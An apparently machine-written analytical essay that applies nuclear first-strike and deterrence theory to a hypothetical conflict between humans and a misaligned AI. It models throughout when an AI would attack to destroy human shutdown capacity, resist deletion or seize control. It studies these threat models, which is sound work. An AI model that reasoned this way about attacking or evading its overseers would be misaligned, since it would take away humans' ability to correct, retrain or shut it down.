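# First-strike incentives and second-strike survivability in conflict between humans and AI

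## First strikes, retaliation and crisis stability in nuclear strategy

AI systems depend on data centres, power supplies and networks. Denial capacity is the human ability to destroy or switch off that equipment. A misaligned AI is an AI system, or a group of them, pursuing goals that conflict with what humans want. Denial capacity may deter such an AI from attacking people, but it also gives the AI a reason to attack, because it would have far less to fear once it had destroyed the human means of reaching its data centres. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on how much of the capacity would still work after an attack.

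American nuclear strategists faced this problem in the 1950s, though for them it concerned bombers rather than denial capacity. Writers on conflict between humans and AI borrow much of their vocabulary from these strategists.

### The bomber-base studies

In 1951 the US Air Force staff asked RAND, a research organisation in California, how American bombers would fare under atomic attack. Basing bombers near their targets saved fuel and tanker aircraft. But nearby bases looked much worse when Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, considered the enemy's distance from each base and included bombers lost on the ground in its cost. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, later estimated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby bases as it could at intercontinental range.

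Bombers based in the United States were not safe either. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) modelled a series of Soviet attacks on the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would carry out most of any American retaliation. In one attack, set in 1956, 148 Soviet bombers fly in low at night, along routes that avoid most of the radar, and detonate 102 bombs over their targets. The Americans lose 95 per cent of their aircraft. The raid uses only about a fifth of the Soviet long-range force. So few bombers were enough because the vital parts of the American force were at 35 places in the United States, with an average of half an hour's radar warning, and a single bomber over a base could destroy 65 on the ground. RAND also modelled a case more favourable to the defenders, with four hours' warning. Most of the aircraft then got away, but at most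 12 per cent of them were ready to fight, and a second wave destroyed the escaped aircraft at the airfields they had fled to.

These attacks were hypothetical. RAND thought it had underrated Soviet strength and overrated American performance, but its attack for 1961 used 250 Soviet intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had only a handful that year. The error weakens RAND's timetable more than its argument, which was that unprotected forces were vulnerable. RAND had also examined American forces that were larger and better than the Soviet ones before the attack, and found that what survived was nearly powerless. RAND wrote that an enemy facing a large but unprotected force "could win if and only if he struck first", so such a force would give the enemy a reason to attack even though it was built to prevent one.

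RAND proposed some fifty measures to protect the Strategic Air Command, including radar cover to the south, shelters, spare airfields and quicker procedures for getting aircraft off the ground. Together they would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the command and its defence. RAND found this spending vital at every force size it studied, but took no position on whether the country needed more bombers.

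### Striking second

Wohlstetter's essay, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, brought the argument to the public. Its central distinction is between first-strike and second-strike capabilities, which people tended to confuse. A first strike is an attack made before the opponent's, and it is disarming if it removes the opponent's ability to retaliate. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," Wohlstetter wrote, so the forces a country has in peacetime are a poor guide to its ability to deter. Deterrence depends on their survivability, which is the chance that they can still do their job after an attack meant to destroy them.

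The essay's best-known target was a remark by the journalist Richard Rovere, who held that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter assumed, in Rovere's favor, that the ten bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that would withstand anything short of a crater opening beneath them. The chance that any one of them would survive an attack by ten thousand missiles was still about one in a million. Rovere had assumed the bombs would be delivered without considering whether the bombers would survive to carry them.

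Survival is only one step. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents;
- survive the attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory;
- get past the defences there;
- destroy its target in spite of shelters and dispersal.

A force that fails at any one of these hurdles does not retaliate, and the losses compound. If each bomber had a four-in-five chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, and the chances were independent, about one in three would clear them all. Measures that help at one hurdle can hurt at another. Submarines hide well, but an order may not reach them. Spreading bombers over more bases makes each base a less valuable target, yet a missile costing sixteen million dollars could still destroy a squadron costing half a billion over five years. Even after allowing for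 missiles that miss or fail, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour.

### Deterrence without crisis stability

Deterrence holds when an attacker would lose more than it gained. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by attacking first, even if it feared that war was near. The difference appears in a crisis, which CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes as an intermediate point between peace and war. In a crisis, governments threaten each other and ready their forces, and one side can mistake the other's routine precautions for the start of an attack.

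Suppose two states can each do terrible damage to the other, whichever strikes first. Neither suffers any damage if they stay at peace. A state that strikes first destroys part of the other's arsenal and suffers 60 units of damage from the rest, while a state that waits and is hit suffers 100. When neither expects an attack, deterrence works, because striking first would bring 60 units of damage instead of none.

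Suppose that in a crisis one government puts the chance that the other is about to attack at *p*. Its expected damage is 100*p* if it waits and 60 if it strikes first. Once *p* passes 0.6, striking first is the less damaging choice, even though the retaliation would be as severe as before. If a first strike cut the damage to 10, the threshold would fall to 0.1. If the arsenals were so well protected that the attacker would also suffer 100, no value of *p* would make attacking better than waiting. Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's, which the economist Thomas Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

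Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, describes how, when war is likely enough, a pre-emptive strike may look like the least bad option even though it cannot prevent devastating retaliation. A first-strike advantage makes such an attack possible but not inevitable. Powell constructed games that stay completely stable despite that advantage, and set out four general conditions that ensure this stability.

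In the most extreme case, which Wohlstetter compared to a Western gun duel, each side can destroy the other's forces and society if it fires first. There is then no deterrence or crisis stability, and firing first is the only reasonable hope of survival.

"Strategic stability" is a looser term that is often used for the same idea. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, adds a second condition, that neither side has an incentive to build more nuclear arms. Even in the narrow sense, stability removes only the pressure to attack for fear of being second. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that a government could still go to war deliberately if it decided that its core interests required it.

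### Counterforce, pre-emption and prevention

Counterforce attacks target an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities or economy. A disarming first strike is the most ambitious form of counterforce, and it is extremely hard to carry out against a large nuclear power. According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker would have to simultaneously prevent a launch on warning, find and destroy every submarine and mobile launcher, hit the silos, and stop any remaining missiles. Even a nearly perfect strike may leave the attacker with devastating losses.

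Armed forces still have reason to want such weapons, because destroying the enemy's missiles before launch would save lives at home if war came. A 2017 talk at an American Physical Society meeting described how better accuracy limits the damage in a war but also makes war more likely, by improving the odds of a successful first strike. Weapons that are both threatening and vulnerable are the worst case. In the late 1950s the United States was preparing to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet attack and, according to press reports, without bomb-resistant shelters. Wohlstetter thought such a force would "tend to provoke rather than to deter". The missiles would add little to retaliation because few would survive an attack, but they could do great harm if fired first, and a Soviet planner might reasonably conclude that this was their purpose.

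A side attacks pre-emptively because it believes the other side will attack soon, as in the numerical example above. It attacks preventively because it believes the other side will be stronger later, which can happen without a crisis. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of prevention. Survivable forces remove the benefit of pre-emption. They do less to discourage preventive attacks, because they make attacking now more dangerous without changing the expectation that the other side will grow stronger.

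In the 1950s, some Americans proposed pre-emption as a substitute for protecting US bombers. RAND rejected the idea, partly because a democratic government makes its most serious decisions slowly and after wide consultation, which could reveal the plan. RAND added that even a preventive war would require a protected force to hold off the enemy while the country prepared.

### Humans and AI as the two sides

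In the human-AI case, the AI takes the place of the Soviet planner, and human denial capacity takes the place of the bombers. Goldstein allows for the AI side to be a single very capable agent, a swarm of identical copies, or an organisation of different systems under some agreement, and argues that the structure of the conflict matters more than which of these it is. Human denial capacity may also be spread among governments, armed forces, and the companies that run data centres and power grids.

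A first strike by the AI would be counterforce in the strict sense, aimed at the weapons, switches, communications and people through which humans could reach its infrastructure. The human second strike has no exact nuclear counterpart. The AI needs data centres both to exist and to fight, so an attack on one both punishes and disarms it. Humans could also use their denial capacity before the AI had done anything, so it resembles the Thor missiles as much as a protected retaliatory force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that both sides might then have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

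The theory applies only to a middle range of AI power. An AI far weaker than humanity may have hostile goals, but it cannot destroy enough denial capacity for a first strike to be an option. If the AI is far stronger, retaliation could not seriously harm it. Goldstein compares this case to people stepping on ant-hills. As the gap in power widens, conflict harms the stronger side less, until there is nothing left for strategic models to explain. Deterrence matters in between, where the AI could seriously damage human forces and humans could still seriously damage what the AI needs.

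These limits probably depend on a system's hardware as well as its intelligence. A highly capable system that depends on a few large data centres may fall inside the range, while a less capable one that can run on scattered hardware beyond anyone's reach has already partly left it. Human preparation also shifts the limits, since a country that hardens its denial capacity raises the level of power an AI would need to disarm it.

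This literature is theoretical and concerns future systems. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still call superintelligent AI "only a theoretical possibility". Nuclear theory is also untested, since no state has attempted a disarming nuclear strike on another. Both literatures assume an opponent that weighs costs. Wohlstetter wrote about deterring "a rational enemy", and Goldstein assumes that both parties will by and large act rationally. However, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) expresses doubt that the threat of retaliation could coerce an uncontrolled AI at all.

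## When attacking first pays for an AI

An AI that weighs consequences would compare the expected outcome of attacking with that of leaving humans alone. A simple model of this comparison needs only four quantities. The model and its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real system. It is mainly useful for finding out which quantities matter and whether each makes attacking more or less attractive.

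### The threshold

Let destruction be worth 0 to the AI, and control of everything without a fight be worth 1. Peace, in which the AI keeps operating within the limits humans set, is worth *w*. A successful takeover is worth 1 − *c*, where *c* is the value the AI loses through the fighting and through the loss of human labour, which it may need for repairs, electricity and new chips.

Neither choice is safe. If the AI waits, humans may destroy it anyway, perhaps because they distrust it, and the chance of this is *q*. If it attacks, humans may destroy it with whatever they have left. That chance is the retaliation probability, *s*. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*w* on average and attacking is worth (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*), so the AI attacks when

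(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) > (1 − *q*)*w*.

Solving for *s* gives the threshold

*s*\* = 1 − (1 − *q*)*w*/(1 − *c*).

The AI attacks if *s* is below *s*\* and keeps the peace if *s* is above it. The threshold is lower when peace is better for the AI or a takeover would bring it greater losses, so a weaker threat of retaliation is enough to deter it. A higher *q* raises the threshold because waiting is more dangerous. If *s*\* is negative, the AI keeps the peace even when humans could not retaliate at all.

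Ellsberg (1960) used the same reasoning. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* described the Soviet Union as choosing between "Strike" and "Wait", and asked how likely an American attack would have to seem before Strike became the better choice. Ellsberg called this probability the critical risk. It equals the difference in value between no war and striking first, divided by the difference in value between no war and being struck first. It was 0.6 in the earlier example of two states in a crisis. The AI model is a special case of Ellsberg's, solved for the quality of the retaliation instead of the perceived probability of attack.

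### Two AIs and three levels of human capacity

Suppose that one AI, the contented AI, does well out of peace (*w* = 0.8) and would lose a lot in carrying out a takeover (*c* = 0.3). Another, the greedy AI, gets less from peace (*w* = 0.6) and would lose little in carrying out a takeover (*c* = 0.1), which matters as much here as its greed.

Each AI may face humans in one of three positions. If the humans have no denial capacity, *s* and *q* are both 0. If they have a vulnerable capacity, the chance that they will destroy the AI in peacetime, *q*, is 0.2, but a first strike would remove nearly all of their means, leaving *s* at 0.05. If they have a survivable capacity, *q* is still 0.2, but *s* is 0.6.

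| Human denial capacity | Contented AI: value of attacking / waiting | Its choice | Greedy AI: value of attacking / waiting | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0, *q* = 0) | 0.70 / 0.80 | Keeps the peace | 0.90 / 0.60 | Attacks |
| Vulnerable (*s* = 0.05, *q* = 0.2) | 0.665 / 0.64 | Attacks | 0.855 / 0.48 | Attacks |
| Survivable (*s* = 0.6, *q* = 0.2) | 0.28 / 0.64 | Keeps the peace | 0.36 / 0.48 | Keeps the peace |

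When *q* is 0.2, the threshold *s*\* is about 0.09 for the contented AI and about 0.47 for the greedy one.

The vulnerable capacity causes a war only with the contented AI, which doesn't want a takeover for its own sake and would have left defenceless humans alone. It attacks to escape a one-in-five chance of destruction, and it can do so because the humans' means of destroying it are easy to remove. The greedy AI attacks defenceless humans too, so a vulnerable capacity merely fails to deter it. Only a close to even chance of retaliation does.

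Rearranging the inequality separates the humans' side from the AI's. The AI attacks when (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*) is greater than *w*/(1 − *c*). The left-hand side describes the humans' denial capacity and equals 1 when they have none. If *s* is smaller than *q*, meaning the AI is in more danger from humans at peace than after it has attacked them, the capacity makes an attack more attractive than it would be without one. If *s* is larger than *q*, the capacity makes an attack less attractive. A country that builds the means to destroy data centres first and plans to protect those means later may therefore be worse off in the meantime than if it had built nothing.

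The contented AI only narrowly prefers to attack. If *q* fell below about 0.17, it would keep the peace even though the humans' capacity was still vulnerable. No reduction in *q* would stop the greedy AI from attacking, because it values attacking at 0.855 and a perfectly safe peace at only 0.6. The value of *q* can also rise as each side comes to fear the other.

### What an AI would give up by fighting

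Much of the disagreement about AI takeover can be stated as disagreement about *w* and *c*. In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option (an unintended grab for power) with its best alternative. The AI's satisfaction with the alternative corresponds to *w*. The appeal of the rogue option depends on the AI's ambition (how much it values the power), its inhibition (how much it dislikes what it must do to get the power), its aversion to failure, and its chance of success. The threshold model includes inhibition in *c* along with the material costs, and sets the value of failure to 0.

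Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million. She may decide against it because she likes her job, objects to lying and stealing, would have to spend the money on the run, or fears getting caught. An AI could likewise have several reasons not to attack, and fear of retaliation is only one of them. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature overlooked the others because it assumed an AI so capable that it could take over easily and by many routes. Such an AI need not worry about failing and can choose a route that its inhibitions don't rule out. In the threshold model, *s* and *c* are then both close to 0, and the AI attacks unless peace is nearly as good for it as owning everything.

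Opinions about *w* differ widely for AIs that are not so far ahead. Matthew Barnett, commenting in July 2024 on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argued that violent takeover has large downsides compared with gaining power lawfully and peacefully, even for agents that do not share human values. His view is close to the case of the contented AI. Another commenter on the same essay expected almost no overlap between AIs' values and ours, and so guessed that AIs without an assured victory would value their best peaceful option at very close to zero. If *w* were 0.05, with *c* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.2, the threshold would be about 0.96, and retaliation would have to be almost certain. Neither commenter had data on this. If Barnett is right, a modest human capacity to retaliate would be ample, but if the other commenter is right, almost any capacity would be too weak.

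*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives the closest published model of the AI's decision. The AI earns one unit of reward at each time step while it runs, and humans shut it down with probability *p* at each step. It can either cooperate with humans or "confront" them. If it confronts them, it loses *C* units of reward once, earns nothing for that step, and then runs for ever with no risk of shutdown. A reward one step away is worth γ times as much to the AI as a reward now, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and *p* at 1 per cent, cooperating is worth about 50.25 units and confronting is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI confronts humans if *C* is below about 48.75. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and *p* at 10 per cent, confronts them only if *C* is below about 3.74.

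Cooperation would be worth 100 units to the patient AI if humans never shut it down. A 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step reduces that value by about half, which corresponds to a *q* of about 0.5. A small but permanent risk can therefore matter as much as a large one to an AI that plans far ahead.

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, so *s* is 0 and humans cannot deter the AI by threatening to retaliate. If retaliation ended the patient AI's rewards with probability *s*, and *C* were 1, confronting would be worth 99(1 − *s*) − 1, and a retaliation probability above about 0.48 would deter it. The AI in this model also earns the same reward per step under human control as after a takeover, so its only reason to confront humans is to avoid shutdown. Without that risk, it would not confront them even if *C* were 0. The model does not cover AIs that would earn more after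 a takeover.

Saklakov nevertheless concludes that a misaligned AI would almost always try to remove human control, citing an earlier theorem that most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. The paper's own thresholds do not support such a general conclusion, since a confrontation cost of 50 is enough to keep even the patient AI peaceful.

### What retaliation requires

The retaliation probability is a product of three others:

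*s* = (chance that forces survive) × (chance that someone gives the order, if forces survive) × (chance that the retaliation works, if forces survive and someone gives the order).

This is a shorter version of Wohlstetter's list of hurdles, and the probabilities multiply in the same way. Suppose that the forces have an even chance of surviving, that the survivors have an even chance of getting an order, and that an ordered attack destroys what the AI needs four times in five. The chance that retaliation succeeds is then only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. That would deter the contented AI, whose threshold is about 0.09, but it is less than half the greedy AI's threshold.

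Improving one factor may not be enough. If humans made their forces certain to survive and changed nothing else, *s* would rise to 0.4, still below the 0.47 needed to deter the greedy AI. Raising both survival and the chance of an order to 0.8 would bring it to 0.51. If all three factors were equal, each would have to be about 0.78. Survival depends on where people put their equipment and how they protect it, the chance of an order depends on who has the authority and information to act, and the third factor depends on how much the AI still needs from the sites that humans can reach.

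The conditions in the formula matter because peacetime figures will usually make *s* look too high. A communications link that works 99 times in 100 on an ordinary day may do much worse after an attack that has just destroyed half the forces. But if one cause would disable both the forces and their communications, multiplying the two overall averages would make *s* look too low, because whenever the forces survive, the communications probably have too.

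Several independent forces can deter an attack that one alone would not. If three groups each have a 0.2 probability of retaliating, and each could carry out the full retaliation alone, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. That is just enough to deter the greedy AI. But the groups must actually be independent, and an AI planning a first strike would look for a way to disable all three at once.

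### Measures from nuclear strategy

Strategists have summarised the same problem in other ways. One formula appears in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a study of the race to build artificial general intelligence that uses a nuclear standoff for contrast. In the nuclear case π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *V* is what the attacker gains if it does, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the cost of making the strike. Waiting is worth 0. Striking is then worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, which is positive only if the prize is larger than

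*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 95 per cent chance of disarming the enemy is justified when the prize, *V*, is at least about 16. If the chance is 40 per cent, *V* must be at least 175. Survivable forces make the attacker both more likely to suffer *D* and less likely to gain *V*.

For an AI, 1 − π is the probability of retaliation, and *D* is the value of the peaceful future it would forfeit, (1 − *q*)*w*. If the AI expects nothing from peace, *D* is zero. The threat of destruction then gives it no reason to hold back, and only the cost of the attack and the chance of failure count against attacking.

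Tan's main result concerns two developers racing each other. If the winner deploys an unsafe system, the catastrophe ruins both of them, so the same expected loss appears in the value of leading and in the value of following. The loss cancels out, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the point at which they deploy. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which each developer would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though deploying has a negative expected value. A similar cancellation occurs in the threshold model. The human capacity to destroy the AI deters it only if waiting is safer for the AI than attacking. When *s* equals *q*, the AI runs the same risk of destruction either way, and the human capacity doesn't affect its choice, however destructive that capacity is.

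The other measure comes from Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at RAND. Kent thought that analysts should compare the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and possibly being struck, and not only with the cost of peace. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, evaluated American and Soviet forces on that basis, and in 1989 Kent and Thaler condensed the comparison into an index. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, which RAND published in 2008, explains the formula. The cost of a nuclear war to one side is

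*C* = *D*(own) + 0.3 × (1 − *D*(enemy)),

where each *D* is the fraction destroyed of what that side values. The second term counts the enemy's survival as a cost, but at a lower weight, because governments care more about limiting damage at home. If each side lost 70 per cent, the cost to each would be 0.79. Each side has a cost when it strikes first, *C*₁, and a cost when it strikes second, *C*₂. The index of first-strike stability is

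(*C*₁/*C*₂ for the United States) × (*C*₁/*C*₂ for the Soviet Union).

The index is 1 if neither side gains anything by going first, and 0 if either could reduce its cost to nothing by going first. For example, if whichever side strikes first loses half of what it values and destroys 80 per cent of what the other values, *C*₁ is 0.56 and *C*₂ is 0.95 for both sides, and the index is about 0.35. Kent used the index to compare one set of forces with another, and did not treat any score as safe.

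Some results surprised people. Cutting the number of weapons could make a first strike more tempting if the remaining ones were easier to hit. Sending more submarines to sea early in a crisis made a first strike less tempting, although it looks like preparation for war. Some cheating on arms treaties could also be stabilising, because an enemy that knows hidden weapons exist but not where they are cannot target them.

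Kent's index covers both sides, whereas the threshold model covers only the AI's decision and takes human behaviour as given. But the index includes neither the value of peace nor the likelihood of an attack. The contented and the greedy AI would therefore get the same score if they stood to suffer and inflict the same damage, even though deterring the greedy one requires a retaliation probability more than five times as high. Kent also deliberately left out stress, bad information and misjudged intentions as unquantifiable.

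### What the model omits

In the threshold model the AI ends up either intact or destroyed, but real retaliation might leave it with a third of its data centres. This would hardly matter if the AI's losses were proportional to the hardware destroyed, because losing 60 per cent for certain would then be equivalent to a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. But the losses may not be proportional. Kent estimated that 2,000 weapons could destroy about 80 per cent of what the United States valued but only about 55 per cent of what the Soviet Union did, because American assets were more concentrated. An AI that depends on a few large sites would similarly lose most of its value early, while one that could rebuild from a small remnant would lose little until its last site was destroyed.

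The model also has no separate term for attitudes to risk, because Ellsberg's values already reflect how a decision-maker ranks gambles. If *w* and 1 − *c* are instead shares of the world's resources, they first need converting into such values. If the greedy AI is cautious and values resources by their square root, so that each extra share matters less to it than the one before, its threshold falls from 0.47 to about 0.35. If it likes gambling and values resources by their square, the threshold rises to about 0.64. How real AI systems treat risk is an empirical question.

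The AI will also be unsure of *s*, and it will act on its own estimate rather than the true value or the humans' estimate. In the model, only the average of that estimate matters. An AI that thought 0.05 and 0.6 equally likely would behave as if *s* were 0.325, which is enough to deter the contented AI but not the greedy one. Uncertainty can therefore make a weak human capacity a better deterrent than it would be if the AI knew *s*, and a strong capacity a worse one.

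Because estimates are rough, the size of the gap between the values of attacking and waiting matters, as well as which is higher. Ellsberg thought deterrence was more reliable when the gap was wide, because it could then withstand a sudden change in circumstances. When it faces the survivable capacity, the greedy AI prefers peace by only 0.12, and would attack if *w* dropped from 0.6 to below 0.45. Saklakov suggests ignoring any incentive to attack that improves the AI's prospects by less than 5 per cent. Under that admittedly arbitrary rule, the contented AI's incentive to attack a vulnerable capacity would be ignored, because attacking improves its prospects by only about 4 per cent.

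Finally, the model treats *w* as fixed, although humans could raise it by offering the AI a better peace. In the bargaining theory that Goldstein applies to humans and AI, war needs explaining because fighting causes losses, so a deal could in principle leave both sides better off. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a short teaching page, notes that an advantage from striking first can rule out every such deal, but only if it is larger than the losses from war, which the page describes as rare. In the example with the vulnerable capacity, a small concession would satisfy the contented AI, which keeps the peace once *w* rises above about 0.83. The greedy AI is the rare case, because attacking is worth 0.855 to it, while even an offer of everything a takeover could bring would be worth only 0.8, since humans might still destroy it afterwards. To make any deal possible, humans would first have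 to convince it that *q* was below about 0.15.

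## How mutual fear and shifting power lead to attack

The threshold model treats *q*, the chance that humans destroy an AI that has left them alone, as fixed. But humans would decide whether to attack partly by guessing what the AI was about to do, and the AI would make similar guesses about them. War can then start because each side expects the other to attack, even if neither wants war.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

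Schelling illustrated the problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may expect the householder to shoot, and so shoot first. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, quote the next step, in which the householder fears that the burglar "may think that I think he wants to shoot", and this reasoning can continue indefinitely.

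*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling 1958; later chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960) examines whether mutual fear of attack could trap two rational players who both understand their predicament. It considers a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows as each side takes account of the other's fear.

Humans and an AI could get into the same loop. Suppose that, with no fear on either side, there is a 5 per cent chance that humans will attack the AI and a 5 per cent chance that it will attack them, whether from greed, error or a policy of switching off suspect systems. Suppose also that each percentage point of danger to one side adds *k* percentage points to the chance that it attacks first. If *r* is the chance that the AI attacks, then

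*q* = 0.05 + *kr* and *r* = 0.05 + *kq*,

and both settle at 0.05/(1 − *k*).

When *k* is 0.5, the chance of attack doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. When *k* is 0.8, it rises from 5 per cent to 9, then to about 12 and 15, and levels off at 25. At 0.95, attack becomes certain. The contented AI of the previous section, facing a vulnerable human capacity, attacks once *q* passes about 0.17. A danger of 5 or 10 per cent would therefore not lead it to attack, but the 25 per cent produced by stronger mutual fear would.

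The value of *k* depends on how much a side gains by going first. Survivable forces reduce that gain, so they weaken the loop. If the retaliation probability were 0.6 instead of 0.05, the contented AI would tolerate a *q* of up to 0.65, and humans who knew this would have less reason to fear it.

Theorists disagree about whether rational opponents would get caught in such a spiral. In his influential 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon notes that Powell found none between rational adversaries. Baliga and Sjöström do find one, in a model where each player knows how much it would itself suffer from acting aggressively, but not how much the other would. Humans and an AI would probably know little about each other's motives, so this model seems closer to their situation.

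### Fear between humans and AI

Much of the early writing on AI risk concerned an AI that causes a catastrophe by pursuing its assigned goal in a way its creators had not anticipated. In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Totschnig (2025) argues that these writers neglected the possibility that an AI could come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If humans and the AI are each vulnerable to the other, the result could be all-out war. Totschnig concludes that searching for ways to control an AI could help cause the catastrophe that the search is meant to prevent.

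The threshold model supports this conclusion if the AI could destroy the means of shutdown in a first strike, but not if the means of shutdown would reliably survive. Limits on what the AI can reach are a separate case, because they make a takeover harder without putting the AI in more danger.

Rendall and colleagues raise a similar worry in a paper that is mainly about rivalry between the United States and China. They think that humans could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. Humans would therefore feel pressure to act early, and the AI would anticipate this. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. The discussion is only a few sentences long and contains no model, so it doesn't establish how large the advantage of striking first would have to be to outweigh a preference for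 cooperation.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) offers a model of conflict between humans and AI. It starts from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent, and software companies routinely retire old versions. The AI could not pursue its goals after deletion, so it has reason to resist. Governments would then side with the company, so the AI would have to contend with far more people than its owner. The company gets the benefits of a shutdown but shares the risk of the AI's response with everyone else.

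In the model, each side can either attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are as follows, with the humans' first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein derive these numbers from four assumptions:

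- a successful attacker gains resources that the loser would have used;
- attacks destroy some of what the two sides are fighting over;
- attacking is better than having to defend;
- a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

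Salib and Goldstein also expect an attacker to do as much damage as it can, because an opponent who recovered might strike back devastatingly. They add that one could dispute this by doubting that either side could credibly threaten such a second strike. The human ability to retaliate therefore affects how large an AI's attack would be as well as how likely it is. An AI that attacked despite that ability would have a strong reason to aim for total victory.

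### Attack from greed and attack from fear

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would attack even if it were certain that the other was peaceful, so reassurance is useless. This result depends on attacking a peaceful opponent being worth 5,000. If war damage or retaliation cut that value to 2,500, each side would do best when both kept the peace, and would attack only if it thought the other was likely to attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game.

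If *p* is the chance that the other side attacks, attacking is now worth 1,000*p* + 2,500(1 − *p*) and ignoring is worth 3,000(1 − *p*). Attacking is the better choice once *p* is above one-third. Peace is stable if both sides expect it, and so is war. Anything that convinces each side that the other will probably hold back can keep them at peace.

Humans' ability to retaliate could deter the AI. If retaliation reduced the AI's payoff to nothing with probability *s*, attacking peaceful humans would be worth 5,000(1 − *s*), which is below 3,000 when *s* is above 0.4. But peace also requires that humans have a reason not to attack, such as the value of the AI's work or the harm it could do in return. If humans still get 5,000 from attacking a peaceful AI, they will attack whatever it does, and the AI will foresee this and attack too.

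In a related result, Saklakov proves that when humans can respond to the AI's incentives, a stable peace can exist only if confronting them would leave the AI worse off. If the AI would lose nothing, rational humans would see this and shut it down first. The proof assumes that each side knows the other's incentives and, like the rest of the paper, that a takeover always succeeds.

An AI's motives determine whether it would attack out of greed or only out of fear. The two AIs in the previous section differ in this respect, and only fear can make the contented one attack. Salib and Goldstein's AI is greedy, since it would gain more by attacking peaceful humans than by leaving them alone. They acknowledge that an assurance game could also describe the situation, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to resolve. Their model shows what would happen if both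 sides were greedy, but it is little evidence that they would be.

The payoffs could also form a game of chicken, in which each side would rather give way than fight, so each is tempted to push the other. Baliga and Sjöström note that aggression comes from fear in a stag hunt and from a lack of fear in chicken, so advice that suits one game can be harmful in the other. In earlier work, they found that when fear drives aggression, hawkish outsiders can start a conflict by sending alarming messages. In chicken, such messages do not have this effect, but pacifists can prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down.

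Baliga and Sjöström's model also suggests that making war more damaging can make it more likely, because each side expects the other to concede and so demands more. For example, an AI might extend its control in small steps, confident that humans would not wreck their own data centres over any single step. This reasoning does not apply to a disarming surprise attack, which gives the victim no chance to concede. Baliga and Sjöström note that where players fear such attacks, the prospect of heavy damage combined with a large advantage from moving first could again make fear the main cause of conflict.

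Fearon thinks states could easily solve a pure stag hunt by talking, but humans and an AI might find it harder. A greedy AI would offer the same assurances as a contented one, so humans would learn little from them about which kind they faced. An AI would have a similar problem trusting human promises, because a later government or a new owner could break them.

Even after fighting began, both sides might prefer to keep the war limited. Goldstein treats this as another stag hunt. A limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore wage total war if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

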